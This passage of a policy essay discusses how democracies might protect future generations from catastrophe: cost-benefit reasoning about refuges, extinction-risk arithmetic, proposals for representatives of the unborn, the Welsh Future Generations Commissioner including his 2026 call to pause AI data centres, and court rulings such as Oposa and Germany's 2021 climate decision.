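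If the analysis counts only living people, a lower discount rate would not protect people in the distant future. About 80 percent of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. For a catastrophe in 2150, the share would be almost zero. Mulgan's cheap power station, which leaks radiation after several centuries, would easily pass this kind of analysis because everyone who gets the electricity will be dead before the leak. A policy that considers only the living could also accept some risk of extinction in return for longer or richer lives, as some economists have considered for AI.

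Counting only living people's interests gives almost as little weight to recovery after a collapse. Suppose a shelter could keep a thousand Americans alive through any catastrophe, and each of them would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of dying in one this decade. The shelter would save ten lives on average, worth $70 million before discounting. If it costs more than that, a government that counts only those interests should not build it, even if those thousand people are the only ones who could restart farming and raise another generation.

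Shulman and Thornley call shelters of this kind "pure longtermist goods", because the shelters do much for humanity's prospects but little for people now alive. They accept state funding for such goods if citizens are willing to pay for them. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments, and American agencies have sometimes counted this. The Department of Justice, for example, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each to protect the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

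They don't show that Americans would pay $5, though they have some evidence that people can change their minds. In one set of surveys, 23 percent of respondents thought that extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left a few survivors. That rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to pay anything to agree, and support for a tax might be much lower.

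On this proposal, future people count only as much as living people are willing to pay to protect them. Longtermists can try to persuade voters to care more, but if voters don't care at all, the state has no reason to build the shelter. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly asks who would be worse off if future lives were lost, and holds that policy on catastrophes should rest on the majority's view. This respects voters, but it treats protecting the unborn as a kindness that a state may refuse, which a theory of justice between generations was meant to rule out.

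### How much future there is to save

Longtermists assume that the future is huge, and many of them also think that humanity is in great danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity will survive an average of (1 − r)/r more centuries. With Ord's estimate of one in six, the average is five centuries, which is the sum of the chances of surviving one century (5/6), two centuries (25/36), and so on. Jebari and Adler (2025) note in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that at one in six per century, there is an 84 percent chance that humanity will be gone within a thousand years.

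Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of the future by multiplying the value of one century by the expected number of future centuries. Suppose a government halves the risk for the coming century only. If the risk is one in six per century, the expected number of centuries rises from 5 to 5.5. If it is one in a thousand, the number rises from 999 to 999.5. The gain is half a century in both cases because halving a higher risk removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter, and these effects cancel out exactly.

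If the government cuts the risk by a fixed amount, pessimists should expect a smaller gain than optimists. A cut of 0.1 percentage points adds a century to humanity's expected future if the risk is one in a thousand per century, but only about seven months if it is one in six. At one in six, humanity would last an average of five more centuries if it survived the coming one, so counting the future multiplies the stakes by about six. That is a large multiplier, but far below the many thousands that would make almost any sacrifice worthwhile. It is also smaller than the factor of about twelve between Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefits, $646 billion, and their more realistic one, about $8 trillion.

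Thorstad tries several assumptions more favorable to longtermists. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one, but cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000. If centuries did not become more valuable, even a policy that cut a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century, far more than any government could promise, would gain only about 56 years' worth of value.

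The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Supporters of this view, which they call the time of perils, hold that humanity has dangerous technologies it cannot yet manage, but that if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low. A person who faces a one in five chance of dying each day should fight hard to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has. The table gives some of Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by one tenth, when the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger passes. The gains are measured in centuries like the present one.

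| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the danger must pass soon and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect both. Supporters have appealed to growing wisdom but haven't said how it would make people so much safer. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but the technologies needed for safety can themselves be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but a group that could release a plague on Earth could probably carry it to Mars.

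Jebari and Adler offer a political reason instead. They expect that states will eventually accept a worldwide system of governance, either a world state or something looser like a global European Union, which would make arms races and war between great powers less likely. Thorstad thought international unity would help only modestly, because China already has about 17 percent of the world's people to protect, and even a smaller power would have at most twenty times as many people to care about if it had to care for everyone. Jebari and Adler reply that unity works by removing the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons, so the number of people each government cares about is irrelevant.

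Jebari and Adler are probably right about that, but their forecast is much weaker. They rely largely on the growth of treaties and trade over the past fifty years to show that the change will take centuries rather than millennia, and states could reverse that growth. They also give no figure for how far the risk would fall. If world governance arrived in two centuries and brought the risk down from 20 percent to 1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still add only 1.6 centuries to humanity's expected survival. They claim only that their argument gives reason to think humanity is more likely to survive the following centuries, and perhaps millennia.

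Thorstad's argument is also less decisive than it looks from the table, because nobody knows which row and column are right. Someone who gives only a 10 percent chance to the most favourable combination, in which the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent, should still expect a gain of about 16 centuries. Even a fairly small chance that the danger will pass can therefore restore much of the longtermist's case, though it would be a weak justification for cutting anyone's pension.

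The case for Shulman and Thornley's main programme does not depend on how this dispute turns out, and Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today might justify some measures on their own. The case for the shelter depends heavily on it. The people who rebuild from the shelter can expect their descendants to last about five more centuries if the risk stays at one in six per century, but nearly ten thousand centuries if it has fallen to 0.01 percent by then.

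## Whether anyone can speak for people not yet born

If living voters decide how much to spend on shelters, people born in 2150 will get only as much protection as those voters choose to give them. Some political theorists would therefore have somebody vote or object on behalf of future people. Sceptics doubt that anyone can represent future people, or think a democracy shouldn't allow it.

### A spokesman nobody can correct

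Suppose a parliament appoints Anna to speak for the people of 2150, and she opposes a bill to extend the life of an old nuclear power station. If an ordinary member misread her constituents, they would soon tell her and might vote her out. But Anna will never find out whether the people of 2150 would have preferred the cheap electricity and a richer country.

Future people's wishes also depend partly on what people do now. Someone who grows up without forests may not miss them, and someone who has worn Bostrom's surveillance device since birth may find it ordinary. So even if the people of 2150 approved of Anna's work, that would be weak evidence that she had served them well, because her decisions would have helped form their wishes.

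Anna may also claim that future generations want whatever her own party wants. Politicians make similar claims about living voters, but those voters can contradict them.

In *Future Generations in Democracy* (2017), Karsten Klint Jensen of the University of Copenhagen argues that people who want to represent future generations overlook three drawbacks for democracy. First, it breaches political equality, because if a representative of future generations has a vote in parliament, citizens who agree with her have more than their share of influence. Second, it risks distorting debate, because members may argue about what posterity wants when they should be asking whether a reactor is safe. Third, it reduces the autonomy of the living, who lose some control over their own laws.

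These drawbacks would be hard to justify if democracies already looked after future generations well, but Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argues in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that they don't. He calls this presentism, a bias in the laws towards the living. People care more about what is near, and representatives are supposed to respond to the citizens who feel a law's effects. Politicians also hold office for only a few years and want results before they leave. He adds that most modern democracies favour the old, who are numerous, over the young.

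Thompson regards some of this as a virtue, since a democracy is less likely than other governments to sacrifice a generation for a distant utopia. Dictatorships don't seem to do better for future generations. Democracies do better than autocracies on forests, public finances and early schooling, according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the difference.

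### Who is affected

The usual democratic argument for giving Anna a vote is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle explains why a town shouldn't decide by itself to empty its sewage into a river that supplies the next town. Since it covers people who live farther down the river, it may also cover people who live later.

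The non-identity problem makes it hard to argue that future people should be represented because today's decisions affect them. Ludvig Beckman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, explains the difficulty in a chapter of *Representing the Absent*, edited by Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati (2023). If a decision affects only those it leaves worse off than they would otherwise have been, today's energy policy does not affect people who exist because of it and have lives worth living. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö welcomes a similar conclusion. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, he claims that we cannot affect people several generations away, so the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it can still hold without including them.

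That saves the principle by giving "affected" a very odd meaning. On that meaning, the leak did not affect a woman who has radiation sickness from it in 2300. A defender could instead use the threshold test of harm, under which a decision affects anyone it leaves below a decent minimum.

But the principle would still include too many people. In another chapter of the same book, Rudolf Schuessler and Fritz Gillerke point out that if it determined who could vote, people who could live decently only by moving to a rich country would get a vote there, and insurgents could vote in any state that sent troops to their country. Schuessler and Gillerke think that only a narrow principle based on being subject to a state's decisions fits democracy as we know it, and it gives no votes to representatives of future people. Their title, *Voice and No Votes for Future Citizens*, still allows for Anna to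 speak.

Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that inheriting our laws does not make later people subject to our decisions. He thinks a government would need actual authority over them, which one generation is unlikely ever to have over another. A statute passed in 2026 binds people in 2226 only if the officials of 2226 still enforce it, and their parliament can repeal it. However, repealing the law that allowed a waste dump does not remove the waste. Beckman can reply that the dump is then a question of justice rather than democracy, since burdening people is not the same as governing them.

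In the same paper, he rejects the most familiar objection to representing the unborn, that they cannot authorise anyone to do so. He thinks a claim to represent people can sometimes be democratically legitimate without their authorisation. His main objection to representing the unborn is different.

### The power to change the rules

In his 2023 chapter, Beckman grants that a proxy could know what future people need and work hard for it, but argues that this would not make decisions any more democratic from their point of view. In a democracy, people can both take part in decisions and change the rules that determine what they may decide. Beckman would not call a colony a democracy if a governor sent from abroad decided which subjects its freely elected assembly could discuss, no matter how many of its people could vote.

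Most people would agree, but might still think that the elections made the colony somewhat more democratic. Beckman denies this. He thinks that scores for taking part and for controlling the rules should be multiplied rather than added, so a colony that scores 10 for taking part and 0 for control gets 0 overall. On his view, if the unborn cannot control the constitution, giving them a proxy adds nothing to democratic legitimacy.

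He then asks whether they could control it. Some theorists think the people's ultimate power is to make or overturn a constitution without permission from any existing law. An office created by law cannot have that power, and only the living can start a revolution. Others think the power is a legal one, such as a vote on amendments, which a proxy could have. Beckman accepts that this might be enough, but he points out that whether an amendment counts as law depends in the end on what living judges and other senior officials accept.

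The multiplication is the weakest step in Beckman's argument. A Polish plumber living in Lyon can vote in the city's elections but not on the French constitution. On Beckman's view, the plumber's local vote seems to add nothing to the legitimacy of French rule over him, which is hard to believe. Even if Beckman is right, he has shown only that democracy doesn't require a proxy for the unborn. He accepts that our effects on later people raise questions of justice, and a parliament could appoint Anna to help it act justly.

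### Proxies in parliament

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Both the voters and the candidates for these seats would come from what he called the environmental sustainability lobby. These representatives would then answer to living people who cared about posterity, knew something about the environment, and could vote them out.

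Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, objects that members of the lobby would have two votes while everyone else had one. Dobson suggested that they might give up their ordinary vote, but this would not answer Ekeli's other objections. Environmentalists aren't the only people who care about posterity, and they have no special knowledge of public debt or pensions. People also reasonably disagree about what later generations need, and the law would settle in advance which side speaks for those generations.

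Ekeli also thinks the special members would have too little power to stop a short-sighted majority. Their power would depend on how the other members vote. Dobson doesn't say how many seats he wants, but suppose it is 30 out of 300. Whenever the ordinary members split 140 to 130, those 30 would decide the result, even on votes that have nothing to do with the future.

Ekeli would leave elections as they are and give new powers to any third of the members of parliament. If they believed a bill could seriously harm posterity, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum, to be held at least a year later. They would have to present a plausible case, which the bill's supporters would have to rebut. If the two sides still disagreed, a constitutional court would decide, and it could refuse a request it thought was merely tactical. A majority in parliament or among the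 voters would still make the final decision on the bill.

Anna would need 99 colleagues in a parliament of 300, and all of them would have to stand for election. This avoids most of the objections to Dobson's proposal. Ekeli admits that his scheme fails if short-sighted members permanently hold more than two thirds of the seats, and that a minority could abuse it. He hopes the court and the fear of losing votes would discourage such abuse.

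But Anna and her colleagues can delay only what somebody proposes, so they can do nothing if a government never introduces a bill to test wastewater for new germs. The same rule could also delay a law that protects future people. Opponents of a carbon tax could say that it will leave future generations poorer, and a court would struggle to call that implausible. If a danger is moving fast, waiting for the next election could be disastrous.

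### Trustees of self-government

Thompson thinks that any plan to seat representatives of future generations among ordinary legislators is wrong to copy ordinary elections. Because the unborn cannot be constituents in any normal sense, he proposes trustees who don't claim to have constituents. These trustees would protect only future citizens' ability to govern themselves, and leave the rest of those citizens' welfare to others.

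He borrows a phrase from John Locke, who thought people could claim land if they left "enough and as good" for others. In the same way, each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity for democratic decisions as it has. A more demanding version would require each generation to leave as much as it can without reducing its own control.

A trustee needs to know only that the people of 2150 will want some way to decide things together, not whether they will like forests. She doesn't need to know who they will be either, so the non-identity problem matters less. Thompson's trustees would let later people change their voting system or replace a president with a prime minister.

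Thompson models his trustees on the Roman tribunes, whose job was to protect the common people and who could veto laws. The trustees might be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen more or less at random, like one that spent nine months considering electoral reform in British Columbia. They could suspend a measure that seriously damaged future democracy, though a court would have to review the challenge. They could also make a government publish a "posterity impact statement" defending such a measure. Thompson calls these powers speculative gestures rather than concrete proposals.

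Trusteeship suits some catastrophes better than others. A trustee whose job is to protect democracy should prevent a permanent tyranny. But if a plague killed one person in five while parliaments kept meeting and elections took place on time, democracy would survive, and a trustee who kept strictly to her job might have little to say about the deaths. Trusteeship also fits extinction poorly, because Thompson assumes that there will be future citizens to govern themselves.

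A trustee for future generations might oppose some protective measures. An irrevocable treaty banning engineered pathogens would keep people alive by taking a choice away from them. Thompson would allow only limits that a later majority needs to make settled and informed decisions. A supporter of the treaty could argue that people must be alive to decide anything, but governments could use that argument to defend almost any permanent safety law.

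### Considering the future without representing it

Jensen doubts that representing future generations achieves anything ordinary democracy could not achieve with some extra procedures. Parliament could, for example, make the finance ministry publish each budget's effects on people in 2100, and nobody would have to claim to speak for those people. Much of Thompson's scheme would not require such a claim either, since a minister can write an impact statement without a mandate from future generations.

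Thompson objects to making protection depend on how much the living care. But a proxy depends on them too, because a parliament that creates Anna's post can abolish it. And a duty to consider the future can be mandatory. Düvel and Schmidt (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, derive such a duty from the basic rights that future people will have, and think it limits what living voters may decide. It binds a democratic state if a problem threatens those rights, if the state has a feasible and proportionate way to protect them, and if success needs coordinated action over many years. Climate change meets the last condition, because after a certain point no amount of money will undo the damage. Neglected bridges don't, because a later government could repair them in a few years, at greater cost.

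In practice, though, considering the future can easily become form-filling. An official can write "no significant effects after 2100" in a budget, and it will probably stay there if nobody has the job of disputing it. Anna would at least ask how the official knows. The need for someone to ask is a better argument for her post than any claim that future people have chosen her. It would justify giving her access to the documents and a right to speak, but not a vote.

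### Whether catastrophe is an easier case

Anna has a stronger claim to speak for future people when she opposes a plague than when she opposes a motorway. Thompson doubts that we can know whether citizens in the distant future will want national parks, but he thinks we can reasonably assume that they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Christoph Herrler similarly argues in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) that everyone, now and in the future, is entitled to a minimum that includes food, water and safe surroundings. A proxy who asks only for these things has less opportunity to present her own tastes as future people's.

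This presumption can rule out a policy that would clearly leave later people in misery for the sake of a small gain now. It is much less help when every option involves some risk. A woman born in 2150 would surely want the programme from the earlier example, which halves the yearly chance of a disaster, if it cost her nothing. If it meant that she inherited a country a tenth poorer, she might or might not want it. Living people disagree about similar trade-offs, such as whether to buy a house on a flood plain.

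We can know that future people would want to avoid a disaster without knowing how to avoid it. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might leak one that kills millions, or might develop the vaccine that saves them. One person could oppose the laboratory on behalf of a woman in 2150 who doesn't want to die of plague, and another could defend it on behalf of the same woman. They disagree about the chance of a leak and the value of the research, and claiming to represent her doesn't help either of them estimate these.

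Future generations may also have different needs. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for people in 2100, but people in 2200 might then have to keep spraying or face sudden warming. A single representative of future generations would have to choose between the two groups, and neither could object to a bad choice.

Catastrophe makes it easier to know what future people would want to avoid, but not what they would accept in order to avoid it. Düvel and Schmidt's requirement that protection be proportionate doesn't settle this, because somebody alive has to decide what counts as proportionate. Anna's view has no special authority just because she holds it on behalf of people in 2150.

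### The Future Design experiments

Thompson thinks that giving someone the job of looking out for future people can change how she behaves, even if nobody can punish her for doing it badly. Researchers in Japan have tested a similar idea in Future Design, a programme associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), by Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, describes a laboratory game in which groups of three play one after another, like generations. Each group can take a larger sum of money, which reduces what the next group can earn, or a smaller sum, which doesn't.

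In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three players to speak for the groups that would play later. With this spokesman, 60 percent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent without one. The spokesman had no veto and no real mandate from the later players, so the result supports Thompson's claim that a role can matter even if its holder isn't elected.

However, the comparison doesn't settle the dispute between Thompson and Jensen. Naming a spokesman also reminds everyone that later players exist and reveals what the researchers are interested in, so the difference between 28 and 60 percent doesn't show how much of the effect came from having an advocate and how much from the reminder. If the reminder caused most of the effect, a well-designed procedure might do as well as Anna.

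Results also vary by place. When Saijo and other colleagues ran the game in Bangladesh, villagers chose the sustainable option far more often than people in the capital. A government therefore can't assume that a spokesman would affect its own citizens the same way as players in a Japanese laboratory.

The game was also much simpler than any decision about catastrophe. The players knew exactly how much each choice would cost the next group, but nobody knows how much a new safety rule for laboratories will reduce the chance of a plague. The later players were living people rather than strangers born centuries afterwards. Players who gave way to the spokesman lost a little money and didn't have to answer to voters or lobbyists, whereas a minister who gives way to Anna could lose the next election.

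In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the idea outside the laboratory by asking some residents to discuss the town's plans as if they were living in 2060. This was closer to real government than a laboratory experiment, but the residents took on the role for only a few meetings and still had present-day interests, such as the taxes they paid.

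## What offices, laws and courts for future generations have done

At a few meetings in 2015, residents of Yahaba represented the people of 2060. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed someone to represent future generations, Finland has given the task to a parliamentary committee, and judges have heard cases brought on behalf of people not yet born. These examples give some idea of what Anna could achieve if she existed, and how long her post might last.

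Most of these efforts grew out of worries about the environment rather than catastrophe. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compared six institutions and found that only one had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks.

### Israel, Hungary and Finland

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A committee of its members chose the commissioner, who could not have been active in party politics for the previous two years. He could propose bills and comment on others in twelve policy areas, including science, health and technology. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, and because a delayed bill might never pass, Jones and colleagues describe this as an effective veto. The law's official notes mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other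 new technologies, so his remit arguably included engineered plagues.

The commission had a mandate of only five years, and nobody replaced the first commissioner when his term ended. The stated reason was apparently cost, but members of the Knesset also felt that the commission had "received too much authority to interfere in their work".

Hungary's parliament created its commissioner for future generations in 2008, with support from civil society groups and from across the political spectrum. The constitution guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, and anyone who thought a company or ministry was violating it could complain to the commissioner. He could investigate, go to court and call for a halt to the damage, with police support. The office took on more than 200 substantial cases a year and won many of them. But a villager who complains about a rubbish dump today can speak for herself,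 so much of this work would have made sense even without concern for future generations.

In 2010 the Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to write a new constitution by itself. It merged the country's four specialist commissioners into a single ombudsman's office and cut the budget. A deputy in that office still has the job of protecting future generations, but has to ask the ombudsman to act. Jones and colleagues think the old commissioner for future generations had probably made enemies by intervening against both private and government interests.

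Finland's Committee for the Future dates from 1993 and has outlasted both, although it has almost no formal power and cannot delay a bill or act on a citizen's complaint. Its 17 members are MPs, and each party gets places in proportion to its seats in parliament. The government reports on Finland's future every four years and the committee replies. The committee also has to study how new technology will affect society. Jones and colleagues still credit it with substantial impact, because it has put subjects on parliament's agenda and the government has tended to adopt its replies. Those adoptions are limited evidence of impact, however, because the governing parties usually have a majority on the committee, which may recommend what the government already wanted to do.

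| Institution | Who appoints | What it can block or compel | How easily it can disappear | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–2006 | The Speaker, after a committee of members has chosen | Could delay bills, almost a veto | Parliament let a five-year mandate lapse | Notes to the law mention genetic engineering |
| Hungary, 2008–2011 | Parliament | Could investigate, sue and call for a halt to damage | A party with two thirds of the seats replaced the constitution | Only through the environment |
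| Finland, since 1993 | The parties in parliament | Nothing | Parliament could end it, but every party has a stake in it | May choose its subjects; must cover technology |
| Wales, since 2016 | Welsh ministers | Can demand information and a published reply | The Welsh parliament could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote | Not mentioned, but long-term effects are covered |
| UN envoy, proposed | The Secretary-General | Nothing | A Secretary-General could leave the post empty | Could be included, since the UN pact warns of it |

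Jones and colleagues argue that politicians soon abolish any office with enough power to protect future generations, and tolerate only offices too weak to do so. Israel and Hungary fit this pattern, but two cases are weak evidence, and each office was vulnerable for another reason. The Israeli commission was temporary from the start, and the Hungarian office happened to face a government that could rewrite the constitution.

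Britain's Sustainable Development Commission also counts against the idea that weakness helps such bodies survive. It could only advise and criticise, yet the government got rid of it in 2010. It had no statute to protect it and no members of parliament to defend it. Finland's committee may therefore have survived less because it is weak than because its members come from every party and would lose something if it closed.

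Singapore took another approach and put a think tank, the Centre for Strategic Futures, inside the prime minister's office. Since 2009 it has taught civil servants to look for faint early signs of large changes, which suits rare disasters better than most government planning does. It has no power over legislation either. Jones and colleagues doubt that Britain could copy it, because one party has governed Singapore for half a century and can plan further ahead than a party that expects to lose office. The centre is also badly placed to criticise the prime minister because it works for him.

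The United Nations has so far produced mostly promises. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations along with its Pact for the Future, which opens by warning of catastrophic and existential risks. Governments promised to take account of later people's interests and agreed to meet in 2028 to review progress, but they took on no legal duties. They only took note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy. Later reports disagree about whether the post exists. Price writes in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that the UN has proposed an envoy, while Business News Wales reports in *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* that the UN has created the post. Price's account matches the wording of the declaration. An envoy, if appointed, could only advise and persuade.

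### The Welsh Act

Wales has gone furthest in making concern for future generations part of everyday administration. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* at first applied to 44 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards. Each must set objectives for the well-being of Wales, take reasonable steps to meet them, and consider whether future generations will still be able to meet their own needs. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner to act as guardian of future generations' ability to meet those needs. The Commissioner's role resembles that of Thompson's trustees, though it covers more than self-government.

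The commissioner can review any of these bodies, require it to hand over information, and publish recommendations. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, a body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or decides to do something else about the problem. If it uses either exception, it must publish its reasons. The recommendations are therefore not binding, although Jones and colleagues describe them that way.

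Suppose a health board plans to save money this year by closing a clinic that prevents diabetes. The commissioner can obtain the figures and publish a finding that the closure will cost more by 2045. The board can reply that it needs the money now to pay its nurses, and the commissioner then has no power to stop the closure. In Mansbridge's terms, the board has to give an account but faces no penalty. The account may still embarrass the board into keeping the clinic, because living people can read it too.

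The best-known decision associated with the office was the Welsh Government's rejection of a 14-mile relief road for the M4 south of Newport. The government had planned the road for years, and it would have crossed the wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, while a planning inspector recommended it after a long public inquiry. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, turned it down in June 2019. He said that the government couldn't afford it, and that he would have refused it anyway because of the damage to the Levels. Howe's opposition and the Act probably made that refusal easier to defend. But the road would have cost well over a billion pounds and had many other opponents, so nobody can say with confidence that ministers would have built it without her.

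The Act's effects are easier to trace in smaller cases. Price reports that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence, and that the present commissioner, Derek Walker, got the government to deal with pollution in all Welsh rivers rather than only the protected ones. Price's article shares much of its wording with the one in Business News Wales, which suggests that both rely on the office's own publicity. Walker reports in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) that all 13 of the boards that bring local services together are now working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before his 2025 report. This is a real change in what officials do, but the assessments don't by themselves reduce the risks.

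In Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, finds that the Act has changed conversations and some decisions but is "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. Only two of four new regional committees had published their objectives by the legal deadline, and some of the people auditors interviewed there seemed unaware that the Act applied to them. Crompton had asked for a review of the Act in 2020 and asked again five years later.

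Lack of money explains part of this. The Act requires Welsh health bodies to consider the long term but gives them no money to do so. The combined annual deficit of those that overspent grew from £55 million to £183 million in nine years. Managers of bodies in deficit will find it hard to spend on prevention, because the savings come later and may go to someone else's budget.

The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reached similar conclusions in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). It found that progress has been slow and mixed, and that few members of the public have heard of the Act. Mick Antoniw, a committee member, had already warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

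It also found that an accounting rule stopped the commissioner from carrying money over to pay for reviews. The government he was supposed to criticise had therefore, perhaps by accident, made those reviews harder to fund. The committee would like the Senedd to appoint and fund future commissioners. This would protect them from ministers, but not from a hostile majority in the Senedd like the one Israel's commissioner faced in the Knesset.

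Even if all of this worked, the Act would operate over a fairly short period. Audit Wales praises bodies for long-term planning, such as a national park with a vision for 2048 and a fire service with a plan for 2040, but most people who will be alive in those years have already been born.

### The call to pause data centres

In November 2026 Walker asked Welsh ministers to stop approving new AI data centres until they had issued national guidance. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* lists proposed projects in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey with a total capacity of more than 1.4 gigawatts, almost ten times Wales's data centre capacity in 2024. By the early 2030s, south Wales's "AI Growth Zone" alone might need electricity equal to about 13 percent of the country's 2024 generating capacity.

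Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker wants the guidance to explain how the 2015 Act applies to data centres. Walker also wants developers or ministers to publish assessments of the effects on water, energy, land and wildlife, and to count the combined effect of all the projects instead of judging each alone. Communities should have an early say and share in the benefits, according to Walker. In a poll that Walker commissioned, 66 percent of people in Wales were concerned about the effect of data centres on natural resources such as water and energy.

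The government replied that it was already working on a planning policy and would publish an update by the end of the year, but it didn't promise a pause. On 2 December, the enterprise minister announced talks with an investor about another data centre, on a former opencast coal mine at Nant Helen (Shipton, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Ministers had taken one large project in Cardiff out of the council's control, but they did so on 11 November, before Walker's call, so he could not have prompted that decision (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*).

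Walker's demands concern water, energy, wildlife, jobs and fairness between communities. None addresses the danger that AI might itself cause a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody make a pathogen or by escaping its developers' control. His priorities for the new government in *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) were food, energy and nature, and the *Future Generations Report 2025* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025) emphasises the climate, nature and inequality. It is unclear whether the office has ever taken a position on catastrophic AI risk.

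The Act would allow it to, since a disaster that killed most people in Wales would affect later people's ability to meet their needs. But Walker concedes that Wales cannot determine the global direction of AI. Welsh ministers can refuse permission for a data centre but have little say over which models a company runs in it, so a commissioner who wants results has good reason to talk about water use. The case for the pause also hardly depends on the unborn, because the pause would mainly benefit people who are already alive, including the pupils of 14 and 15 who spoke in support of it.

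### What courts have held

Judges are harder to remove than commissioners, and some have been willing to hear claims about future people. In 1990 the Filipino lawyer Antonio Oposa sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, on behalf of a group of children, including his own. The children claimed to represent their own generation and generations not yet born. They wanted the government to cancel every timber licence in the country and issue no more.

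In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines revived a case brought by children that a trial judge had dismissed. The court held that judges could enforce the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. It also held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations, based on what it called intergenerational responsibility.

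The court didn't cancel any licences. It ordered the children to add the licence holders to the case first, and the children never pursued it further. The government later restricted logging in the remaining old forests. By Oposa's account, though, Factoran had begun to act against illegal logging before the ruling and had encouraged the suit.

The statement about later generations made no difference to the result. The children could sue because of their own right to a healthy environment, and the government hadn't disputed that they could. Letting them also represent later generations could even do harm, because a judgment usually binds everyone whom the parties represent. In a 2015 case about oil exploration, Marvic Leonen, a justice of the same court, gave this as one reason for abandoning or limiting the doctrine. If the children had lost Oposa in 1993, the judgment might have bound even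 a woman born in 2050.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court avoided this difficulty by relying on the rights of the living. A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, but left later cuts largely unspecified. Several young people challenged it. In March 2021 the court used an expert estimate that Germany could still emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and found that the law would let the country use up nearly all of that by 2030. Someone aged 15 at the time of the ruling would then live most of her adult life under drastic limits on how she could travel, heat her home or earn a living.

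The court held that the law violated her freedom because it did not specify clearly enough how emissions would fall after 2030. It ordered parliament to correct this by the end of 2022 but left the 2030 target in place. It also said that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights of their own, though the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. Parliament acted within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the law by dropping the binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport.

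This ruling is the strongest of the three kinds of court decision considered here because it changed a national law, and it did so without anyone representing the unborn. But like Cormack's pensions, it relies on overlap between generations, so it does little for people living in 2300.

In 2025 two international courts gave advisory opinions, which explain the law but do not bind states. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations. In July the judges answered unanimously that states have a legal duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty must stop, and may have to pay compensation if someone can show that the breach caused the damage. The court was more cautious about future generations. It said that governments should consider their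 interests as a matter of fairness, and that this principle should guide how judges interpret existing duties, but it did not treat the principle as a separate source of duties.

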